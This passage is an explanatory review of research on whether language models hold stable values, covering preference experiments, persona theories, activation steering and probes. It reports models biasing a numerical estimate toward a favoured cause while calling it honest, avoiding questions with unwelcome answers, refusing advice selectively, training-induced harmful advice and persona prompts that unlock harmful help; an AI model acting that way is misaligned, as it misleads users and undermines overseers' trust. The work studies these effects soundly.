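More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes ended in a tie, and the rest split almost evenly. An effect a quarter the size of the plea's would have produced a win rate of about 57 per cent, well outside the interval.

The result also holds for the models' more ordinary preferences, not just odd ones such as valuing some nationalities above others. These models reliably choose more lives over fewer when asked, but the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better writing than a competition with no prize.

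### Disbelief and full effort

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study, objected that a model can probably tell the scenario is fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. He added that when models wrote out their reasoning, it rarely mentioned that the scenario might be fake.

The harmful outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem that the model believed the stakes were real. One of them was research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Developers train models to avoid helping with such research, and that training may make a model write a worse essay whether or not it believes anyone will build the weapon. But if a preference for saving lives worked as automatically as this aversion, it should have shown up even if the model thought the contest was fictional. Disbelief can therefore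 explain why the preference didn't show up only if the model acts on it just when it believes the stakes are real.

The prompts may also have discouraged the models from acting on the prize. They named the prize, then told the model not to mention it and to focus solely on the topic. An obedient model might take that as an instruction to ignore the prize.

Another possible explanation is that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by comparing texts written for high-ranked outcomes with the texts that had lost easily to those prompted by the plea. The texts for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better.

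It is less clear that the plea made the models try harder. They wrote longer texts (by 66 words for the incident reports) and used rarer words, so the plea may have changed how they understood the task. A similar plea did not improve scores on science, maths and coding benchmarks, where Ackerman thinks models do their best by default. Still, a writer who badly wanted the prize would have tried to work out what the judges liked without being told to.

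There is weak evidence that these models respond more to aversion than to attraction. In the 10 per cent of pairs with the widest utility gap, the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time. The post attributes the higher rate in these pairs to political policies. Models seem to have written worse for the policies they ranked lowest, but they wrote no better for the policies they ranked highest than for an unspecified outcome.

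### Advice, refusals and reading questions

Preferences have more influence on what a model recommends. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed leading models rank 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they tested whether the rankings predicted the models' behaviour.

Advice on which of two entities to support followed the rankings almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This test is easy to pass because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question.

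The refusals are stronger evidence that preferences guide what models do. Models often declined to advise on donations, and the team counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when they ranked the entities low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons depending on the entity. When they refused to advise on their favourites, they nearly always said the decision was personal. For the entities they liked least, they gave that reason in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals and more often said they had to stay neutral.

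The team then ran a test closer to Zhou and Ackerman's competitions. A user needed help with yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and correct answers would win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to be less accurate.

In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. The correlation between accuracy and the model's preference ranking was 0.64, which reflects how regularly accuracy rose with preference rather than the size of the rise. The team could detect such a small difference because it had more than 9,000 questions. A writing contest would not detect an effect of that size, so the two studies are compatible.

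The models also attempted 53 general research tasks and 16 hacking challenges for their five most preferred and five least preferred entities. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference, though they warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

They offer two explanations for the gap between advice and performance. Training to be helpful may push models to do well regardless of who benefits, in which case preferences could still affect performance where that training is weaker or the situation is more ambiguous. Or the rankings may be associations learned from text that are strong enough to rank names but too weak to guide the model's work. They suggest comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If the first explanation is right, preferences should affect performance less as that training increases.

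### A bet about giraffes

A model's preference for an outcome can also change its answer when the user has asked for accuracy. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The team then swapped the causes and compared the estimates.

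Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would send money to the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while its summarised reasoning described the estimate as honest. Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

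Preferences seem to motivate the model here in a way they didn't in the writing contests, but the two situations differ. The giraffe estimate directly determines where the money goes, and a model can defend many different numbers, so a weak motivation is enough to choose between them. Winning an essay contest takes many small improvements, none of which guarantees the prize. The bet could also send money to a bad cause, so the shift may come from the same aversion to harm that lowered the quality of the essays.

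In another of the team's experiments, models first stated how they ranked leisure activities, and they tended to dislike those that were morally controversial or could harm the user. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two of the activities asked them to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked the activity they had ranked higher more often than chance, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. This is good evidence that a stated preference can carry over into behaviour, since the user had asked for a random choice.

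One result conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If a larger study confirms this, preferences would affect how persistently a model works as well as how it decides close choices. Persistence matters for whether a model could pursue a dangerous goal.

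### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from 10 companies. Each model had to name its choice on the first line and then start work. The models chose between short and long versions of the same chore, between Quora-style questions, and between professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. The team cut answers to the professional tasks short to save money, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

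In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same lengths of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference grew with general capability, most clearly among the nine models that always reason before answering (correlation 0.83).

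The team calls this tedium aversion and argues that training can't easily explain it, because companies want models that will do boring work. But all three tedious tasks have right answers, and none of the creative ones do. Asking for twice as many Roman numerals therefore gives the model twice as many chances to make a mistake, which isn't true of metaphors. A model that prefers tasks it expects to do well would show the same pattern. Ackerman made a similar point in the comments on his post, suggesting that liking a task may amount to predicting how well one will do it.

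Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the team estimated the effect of each label with the others held constant. A high risk of an uncomfortable truth lowered a question's Elo score by 310 points, which means odds of about six to one against the model choosing it over a question whose other labels were the same. Wang and colleagues consider this a covert form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user.

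A model could say that it values honesty and answer frankly whenever it has to, but still avoid questions that call for frankness when it has a choice. This avoidance would be a stable disposition that a direct question might never reveal.

The order of the options also affected the choices, sometimes more than their content did. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two professional tasks by 964 points, or odds of 257 to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when choosing between questions and towards the first when choosing between professional tasks, so a fixed preference for one option letter can't explain its behaviour. Models that reason before answering had much weaker position biases on average.

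These biases complicate the finding that more capable models make more coherent choices. On the Quora questions, preference cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding the six models with strong position biases weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

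Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Those figures are a reasonable measure of how reliably a model chooses. The filtered figures are a better guide to whether capable models have better-ordered values, because a model can stop habitually picking the first option without gaining any values.

### How the available answers change the gap

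A mismatch between what a model says and what it chooses may also come from the form of the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from asking the model which of two values matters more. The revealed ranking came from the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, in which each action favoured different values. By Wang and colleagues' standard, both rankings are stated preferences, since the model never acts on its choices.

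The team varied whether models had to pick a side or could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended.

| Stated values | Choices in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick | Must pick | varies widely between models |
| May stay neutral | Must pick | much higher, e.g. from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | near zero or negative for many models |

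The middle row is the easiest to explain. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. Suppose a model has a firm preference in 60 of them and none in the rest. If it has to choose every time, half of the answers behind its stated ranking are arbitrary. If it can decline, the ranking reflects only its firm preferences, which are the ones most likely to show up in its choices. Even the most decisive model gave a neutral answer to 48 per cent of the abstract comparisons.

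When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many did so nearly every time. The rankings excluded neutral answers, so those models' rankings were based on only a few decisions. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect only a lack of data.

Whether the forced or the free version is more realistic depends on how the model is used. A chatbot can nearly always tell a user "it depends", but an agent deciding whether to send an email has to either send it or not, so its forced choices are the ones that matter.

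The options also affected whether more capable models showed a closer match between their statements and choices. Under the middle arrangement they did, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. When models had to pick a side in both tests, there was no such trend.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its stated values, and it moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs. The reminder should have helped if the models were trying to follow their stated values but losing track of them. It may instead have failed because a list of 16 values is hard to apply, since earlier work found that such reminders helped more with three values than with six.

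Some gaps may also come from mismatched measures. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier studies compared models' behaviour with broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. For example, asking someone whether she intends to floss tonight is a better guide to whether she will than knowing that she is conscientious.

### Steady behaviour with unsteady answers

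The same models can look stable or unstable depending on whether researchers observe their behavior or ask them how they are. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a virtual house for several of Anthropic's models, with four rooms full of letters to read and answer. One room held letters on subjects the model had earlier said it liked. The other three held coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. The models first explored freely, and the experimenters later attached costs and rewards to their choices.

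The models' stated interests correlated reliably with their behaviour in the house, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a questionnaire about their wellbeing, including autonomy and purpose in life. Rephrasing the prompts without changing their meaning generally changed the answers, although the changes weren't entirely random.

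The house test shows that unstable questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than they seem that these models lack stable preferences. A language model may have no settled answer to questions about purpose in life, and its shifting replies to them are poor evidence about which letters it will open in the house.

A researcher could make the opposite error with Zhou and Ackerman's models. Their forced choices were very orderly, and a researcher who saw only those choices might have credited the models with goals that had no detectable effect on their writing. Orderly answers alone also can't support the noisy-expression reading if the stable disposition behind them is only a disposition to answer such questions in a certain way.

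A model's behaviour in a test predicts what it will do better than its stated preferences do, but mainly in similar situations. For example, a model that avoids telling unwelcome truths when it can choose which question to answer may tell them readily when a user asks only one question.

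## Evidence from inside the model on personas and values

A model might rank kindness above profit when it speaks as a nurse but reverse that order when it speaks as a corporate raider. It could have one set of preferences that the role distorts, or a separate set for each role, and its answers alone can't settle which. Some researchers therefore examine activations, the thousands of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. What they look for depends partly on what they think a persona is.

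### One model, many characters

A language model continuing a quarrel between two brothers over a will has to produce what each brother would say, although they want opposite things. The pseudonymous writer janus based an account of language models on this ability in the essay *Simulators* (2022), and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave a related account in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Beckmann and Butlin summarise this simulator view in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). On this view, a model can play a wide range of characters, which last only as long as the role-play, and the model itself is deeply unlike an individual agent.

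If that is right, we have no reason to expect a single set of values behind all of a model's answers. The answers should vary more when the text leaves open who is speaking. A question about shutdown with no context might come from an interview with a robot or from a comic novel, and the two would continue differently. Once a conversation has established a character, the model's answers should agree more often.

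The same ability could make a more capable model look less consistent. Suppose a weak model barely distinguishes the nurse from the raider, while a capable one plays both well. The table gives made-up figures for how often each chooses profit over kindness and how often two of its answers would then disagree.

| | Profit, as nurse | Profit, as raider | Disagreement within a role | Disagreement between roles |
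|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| Capable model | 5% | 95% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

Both models choose profit half the time overall. The capable model would appear much more coherent than the weaker one in a study that repeated one prompt, but much less coherent in a study that varied the role. A capable model may also need fewer cues to change role, so a passing remark could affect it as much as an explicit instruction affects a weaker model.

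### The Assistant as the default character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then deal mainly with this character, and its traits explain much of what the system does.

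On this account, a model's default answers should be more consistent than the simulator view implies. Answers in the Assistant's voice should stay much the same when a question is reworded, and large shifts should occur mainly when the prompt calls up another character. Some random variation could remain if training leaves part of the Assistant's character unsettled. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that a model implicitly assigns weights to hypotheses about who is speaking, and that training shifts those weights. If an Assistant that accepts shutdown had 70 per cent of the weight and one that objects had 30 per cent, the model would accept shutdown in about 70 per cent of new conversations and object in the rest, even if each character were perfectly consistent.

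Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from odd cases of generalisation. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. They explain that a malicious person would slip flaws into someone's code, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because the model is then just doing what it was asked.

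The models' internal activations fit this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after such training and identifies several "misaligned persona" features, which are recurring patterns of activity inside the model. One of them, a toxic persona feature, controls the misbehaviour most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on a character the model could already produce.

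A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the persona selection model. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. This conditional disposition would look like random inconsistency if nobody recorded whether the user was rude. An assistant can write about a spiteful adviser on request without being spiteful, so the persona selection model seems to predict that the training would not change the Assistant's behaviour. However, the Assistant picked up traits more often from characters that resembled it, which makes sense if the model represents the Assistant as one character among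 many.

The persona selection model is harder to test when a model contradicts itself within one reply. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was combining conflicting ideas about the Assistant and portrayed it badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but any strange answer could be explained as a poor portrayal, so testing the explanation requires independent evidence of what the Assistant character is like.

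### Locating the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They chose 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, and another model discarded the answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers, which gave the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

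The roles differed most along a line that ran from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles. When they pushed activations along this axis, a method called steering, in two models that hadn't been trained as assistants, the models wrote more as therapists and consultants and less as people with a spiritual calling. The Assistant therefore seems to have developed from helpful human characters that the models could already play before assistant training, as the persona selection model holds.

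Lu and colleagues next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the tested models near the Assistant's end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away. The paper calls this persona drift, though the movement was less gradual than the term suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. The models' position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on their previous position.

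To test whether this movement affects behaviour, the team limited it. They replaced the activations h at selected layers with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v and moves the model up to 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

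The team tried this on Qwen and Llama, with τ close to the Assistant's usual position. Prompts that assigned the models a persona willing to help with harmful requests worked nearly 60 per cent less often, and scores on four tests of ability didn't fall. The team picked the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

Because this was an intervention, it is good evidence that leaving the Assistant's region causes some of the harmful answers. It supports the context-dependent reading, at least for the large shifts that persona prompts produce. But the axis measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, which is a poor guide to what the character values. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon role led to many harmful answers.

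### Values with and without an instruction

A model can favour tradition because of its training or because a prompt instructs it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether these two causes work the same way inside the model. They took 26,334 real user queries that bear on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include benevolence, power and security. Models answered each query once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt instructing them to hold a particular value.

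Another model sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. For each value and condition, the team subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a direction. They call the direction from the unprompted answers "intrinsic" and the one from the prompted answers "prompted". The two directions for the same value overlapped but were not identical.

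Steering shows how much the overlap matters. Han and colleagues added each direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and the table gives the average rise in a value's score across all ten values and five languages. For the last two rows, they first removed the part of one direction that lay along the other.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
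| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, removing the overlap between the two directions cuts the intrinsic direction's effect by nearly three quarters and the prompted direction's by only about a quarter. In free answers, each loses half of its effect. Some of the loss may occur because removing the overlap also shortens each direction, which weakens its push. Still, the prompted direction evidently contains something outside the overlap that matters most on a questionnaire.

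Much of the extra part had little to do with values. The team subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, and the differences pointed in broadly similar directions. Steering along their average made models more obedient in general. It raised the success rate of prompts urging Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset from 13 to 97 per cent.

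When an experiment assigns a model a role and treats the resulting answers as a second set of values, some of the change may come from stronger obedience, which would exaggerate the difference between settings. Steering with the intrinsic direction produced a wider range of words. Answers can therefore vary in wording even when the same internal direction produces them, which is consistent with the noisy-expression reading.

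However, the overlap concerns how a model expresses benevolence when it does so. A model can express a value well without holding it, so the overlap doesn't show which values a model holds.

### Reading preferences from activations

Researchers can study what a model prefers by training a linear probe, which predicts something about the model from a weighted sum of its activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility scores they had fitted, using a model's activations while it read a single outcome. Accuracy rose with model size. The probes did poorly on the smallest models, but on the largest they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utility scores did.

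A probe can succeed without finding a preference, though. If a model ranks outcomes by how many people die, a probe that reads off the number of deaths will predict the ranking very well. The probe also can't show that the model uses that information to choose. A speedometer shows a car's speed accurately, but pushing the needle won't make the car go faster. To find out what causes a choice, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choice changes.

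In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, using a pool of 6,000 tasks, and fitted utility scores to the choices. Probes trained on the models' internal activations predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The team also trained a second probe on a separate program that represents only what a text is about. This second probe predicted the scores less well for both models, so the content of a task doesn't fully explain the result.

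The probe's predictions also changed when the model's preferences did. After the prompt "you adore cheese", the probe gave higher scores to tasks about cheese, matching the change in the model's actual choices. Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. When the two versions were compared, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma.

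The team then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task's description and subtracting it from the other's. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent of the time when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

In Qwen, similar steering had no comparable effect, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. The probe may have found information that Qwen doesn't use, or Qwen may use it in a form that steering at one layer doesn't affect. Even in Gemma, calling the direction a preference direction is an interpretation, because steering along it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, and the model sometimes refused tasks as beneath it.

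### One scale, different scores

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether different personas share this direction. They gave Gemma six personas besides the Assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and a man who enjoys cruelty. A probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should do badly on a persona with opposite tastes. The cruel persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. But when the probe trained on the Assistant's preferences was applied to activations recorded under the cruel persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with that persona's preferences.

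That is a weak prediction, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation. But the pattern held for all 42 ways of training a probe on one persona and testing it on another, with an average correlation of about 0.44. In a related comparison, training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average from 0.49 to 0.71. Steering with the Assistant's direction also controlled every persona's choices. It could make the cruel persona pick helpful tasks, which is evidence against the idea that the direction only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

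A shared representation need not mean that one set of preferences underlies all the personas, as the noisy-expression reading holds. Gemma's personas seem to share a scale but give tasks different scores on it. With the Assistant, the probe scored completed harmless tasks well above harmful ones. With the cruel persona the order reversed, but clearly only in Gemma and only when the team read the probe at the end of a reply. In Qwen the gap only narrowed.

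The noisy-expression reading requires more than a common scale. The same tasks would have to get roughly the same scores whichever persona was speaking, and the differences in choice would have to arise after the scoring. But the preferences of any two Gemma personas correlated at 0.51 or less, and Gilg and colleagues did not find a hidden common ranking. When a probe was tested on a new persona, its errors were biased towards the preferences of the persona it had been trained on, and not especially towards the Assistant's.

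These results favour the context-dependent reading and count against the claim that nothing lasting lies behind a model's choices. However, they cover an extreme case, because the prompts specified what the personas should like. The slacker's prompt, for example, describes effort as its enemy. Vlog scripts and school essays come with no such instructions, so the smaller shifts between deployment contexts might still be noise around a single set of scores. Researchers could help settle this by combining probes with behavioural tests.

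Another result suggests that personas may not always share a representation of preferences. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, probes hardly transferred between it and the Assistant. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the Assistant's. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, probes did transfer to eleven characters trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that small models fit all their characters' preferences into one representation, while larger models have room for separate ones. One character in one large model is limited evidence, but if they are right, inconsistency between personas in capable models would more often reflect separate sets of values.

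### Which entity has the values

When a model gives conflicting answers as a nurse and as a raider, it is inconsistent only if one entity gave both answers, since two people can disagree without either being inconsistent. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for that entity.

The simplest candidate for the individual is the model, meaning the function that its weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report that David Chalmers rejects this partly because a model behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different locations, while one processor handles many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers extends this to what he calls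 a thread, so that the same individual persists if the company switches models partway through a conversation.

Jonathan Birch objects that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because each step of a conversation passes on little more than the transcript and nothing lasts long enough to be an individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's attention mechanism also passes on intermediate results, so the processing of each token can draw on that of earlier ones. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it can draw on 64,000 channels carrying these results (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions).

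This answer accounts well for memory, but a conversation can carry a lot of information forward and still change character halfway, as the therapy-like conversations did. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two more candidates: a persona within one conversation, and a persona as a given model produces it across conversations. They think both of these, and the virtual instance, are hard to dismiss.

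Whether values belong to the virtual instance, the Assistant persona or the model affects how to interpret nearly every experiment on value inconsistency. Most of these experiments ask each question in a new conversation. If the virtual instance has the values, they compare different individuals, and only contradictions within a conversation show that an individual is inconsistent. If the Assistant persona has them, its answers should agree across conversations, and answers from the raider are irrelevant. Every disagreement is evidence of inconsistency only if the model has the values.

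It is also unclear whether anything besides the persona has preferences. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, in which the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end, the model is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. In between, a simple learned mechanism might choose which persona to show. If training rewarded engagement, for instance, the mechanism could keep switching to whichever persona held the user's attention, even though no persona wanted that.

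In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't writing as the Assistant. In one version, it gave the coin an 88 per cent chance of landing on the side that led to a dice problem and a 1 per cent chance of landing on the side that led to a plan for poisoning a city's water. The bias appeared across 50 versions. Before its training as an assistant, the model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

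So the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond its own lines. Both the shoggoth view and the operating system view could explain this, the first by saying that the model itself has acquired the preferences and the second by saying that the Assistant's traits have spread to other voices. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between the two views.

With so many candidates, we could easily make any model look coherent by assigning each inconsistent answer to a new persona, just as we could remove a preference cycle by redescribing the options. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman guard against this by requiring that the beliefs and desires we attribute to an entity be fairly simple and predict its behaviour well, and that we not divide the system too finely to find them. A persona meets this standard if its choices in one conversation help to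 predict its choices in the next.

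## Measurements that could separate the explanations as capability grows

The three explanations of value inconsistency differ in how well some of a model's choices should predict others. If the model has stable values but expresses them noisily, its typical choices in one conversation should predict its choices in any other. If its values depend on context, its typical choices should predict only those it makes in the same setting. If it has no stable values, its choices should predict little beyond how it responds to the same wording.

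### What each reading predicts

The last column names the readings that predict the same result, which the test therefore can't tell apart.

| Test | Noisy-expression | Context-dependent | No-stable-values | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling one prompt | answers scatter around a steady rate | answers mostly agree | answers scatter around a steady rate | noisy-expression and no-stable-values |
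| Averaging over paraphrases | each choice settles at its own rate | the same, within a context | rates drift towards 50% | noisy-expression and context-dependent |
| Changing context | small shifts in no consistent direction | large shifts, which new descriptions of the context reproduce | shifts like those from a paraphrase, which new descriptions don't reproduce | none |
| New cases | one ranking predicts them everywhere | each context has its own ranking that predicts them | no ranking predicts them | noisy-expression and context-dependent, if there is only one context |
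| Choices with consequences | follow the one ranking | follow the ranking for that context | don't follow earlier answers | noisy-expression and context-dependent, if there is only one context |
| Interventions on internal representations | steering works everywhere, and outcomes get the same scores everywhere | steering works, but outcomes get different scores in different contexts | steering has no reliable effect under new wordings | noisy-expression and context-dependent, if there is only one context |

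Resampling is the weakest of these tests. The weights and the prompt fix the model's probabilities, so the rate of each answer stays steady across batches of samples even if the answers don't reflect any values. A context-dependent model may also give different answers across samples if the prompt doesn't make the context clear.

Averaging over paraphrases has a similar weakness, since any set of answers has an average. The averages are informative if they settle on different figures for different choices and predict answers to new paraphrases. The paraphrases must also be versions of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Averaging over more wordings and repetitions reduces the noise from both, but it doesn't remove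 the effect of a fixed setting, such as a temperature of zero.

Changing the context is the only test that separates all three readings by itself. A study within one context can provide evidence against the no-stable-values reading, as the study with rewritten medical dilemmas did, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

### Three models that choose A half the time

Suppose a model picks A over B in 90 per cent of trials in one context, 50 per cent in another and 10 per cent in a third, with the same number of trials in each. Its overall rate is 50 per cent, which looks like indifference.

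If we score each A as 1 and each B as 0, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the rate of choosing A. The total variance is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it splits into two parts:

between contexts = [(0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.32 / 3 ≈ 0.107

within contexts = [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9] / 3 = 0.43 / 3 ≈ 0.143

About 43 per cent of the variance (0.107 out of 0.25) lies between contexts. A model that picks A half the time in all three contexts has the same overall rate and total variance, but none of its variance lies between contexts. Averaging over the contexts would give 50 per cent for both models, and running more trials wouldn't reveal the difference.

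With only one description of each context, the 43 per cent could still come from odd phrasing. The table adds a model that, in every context, picks A 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time under three different descriptions of that context.

| Model | Overall rate of A | Between contexts | Between descriptions of a context | Between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
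| Varies with the context | 50% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Varies with the description | 50% | 0% | 43% | 57% |

If a model's choices change with the context, that fits the explanation that its values depend on context. If they change with how the options are described, that fits the explanation that it has no stable values. A model that chooses each option 50 per cent of the time in every case may be indifferent or may have no view.

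Small samples exaggerate the differences between contexts. If a model's true rate is 50 per cent in every context, ten trials per context would still show, on average, about 7 per cent of the variance as lying between contexts, purely by chance. With 100 trials per context, the figure is below 1 per cent. Researchers have to subtract this amount before they attribute any variance to the context.

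*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) similarly compares the spread of a model's answers to questions about cultural values over ten random seeds with the spread over 30 versions of the prompt and the spread between models. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the study leaves the spread over seeds undefined, because a model that always refused would otherwise look perfectly stable.

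### The same outcomes in five kinds of test

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this kind of split to the method of asking. He took 15 outcomes that bear on a model's own situation, such as shutdown, losing its memory between conversations, or being free to leave a distressing one. Eight models faced all 15 in five kinds of test, five times each:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
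- a game in which the model collects points but one option carries a cost, with the size of the cost given in numbers
- the same game with the cost described in words
- a question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another
- a question about which option the model is about to choose

Three models gave too few usable answers, which left five in the main analysis. Hung found that only 12.4 per cent of the variance between these models' rankings of the outcomes was consistent across tests, while the other 87.6 per cent depended on which test he used. In simulated data with no such dependence, the test-dependent share exceeded 36.5 per cent only one time in twenty, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

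He also calculated how well the average over five tests would carry over to other tests of this kind. The coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.348, equivalent to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.348 / 0.652, or about 0.53. A coefficient of 0.80 needs a ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which is about 7.5 times higher. Because this ratio grows in proportion to the number of tests, a researcher would need about 7.5 times as many tests, or 38 instead of five.

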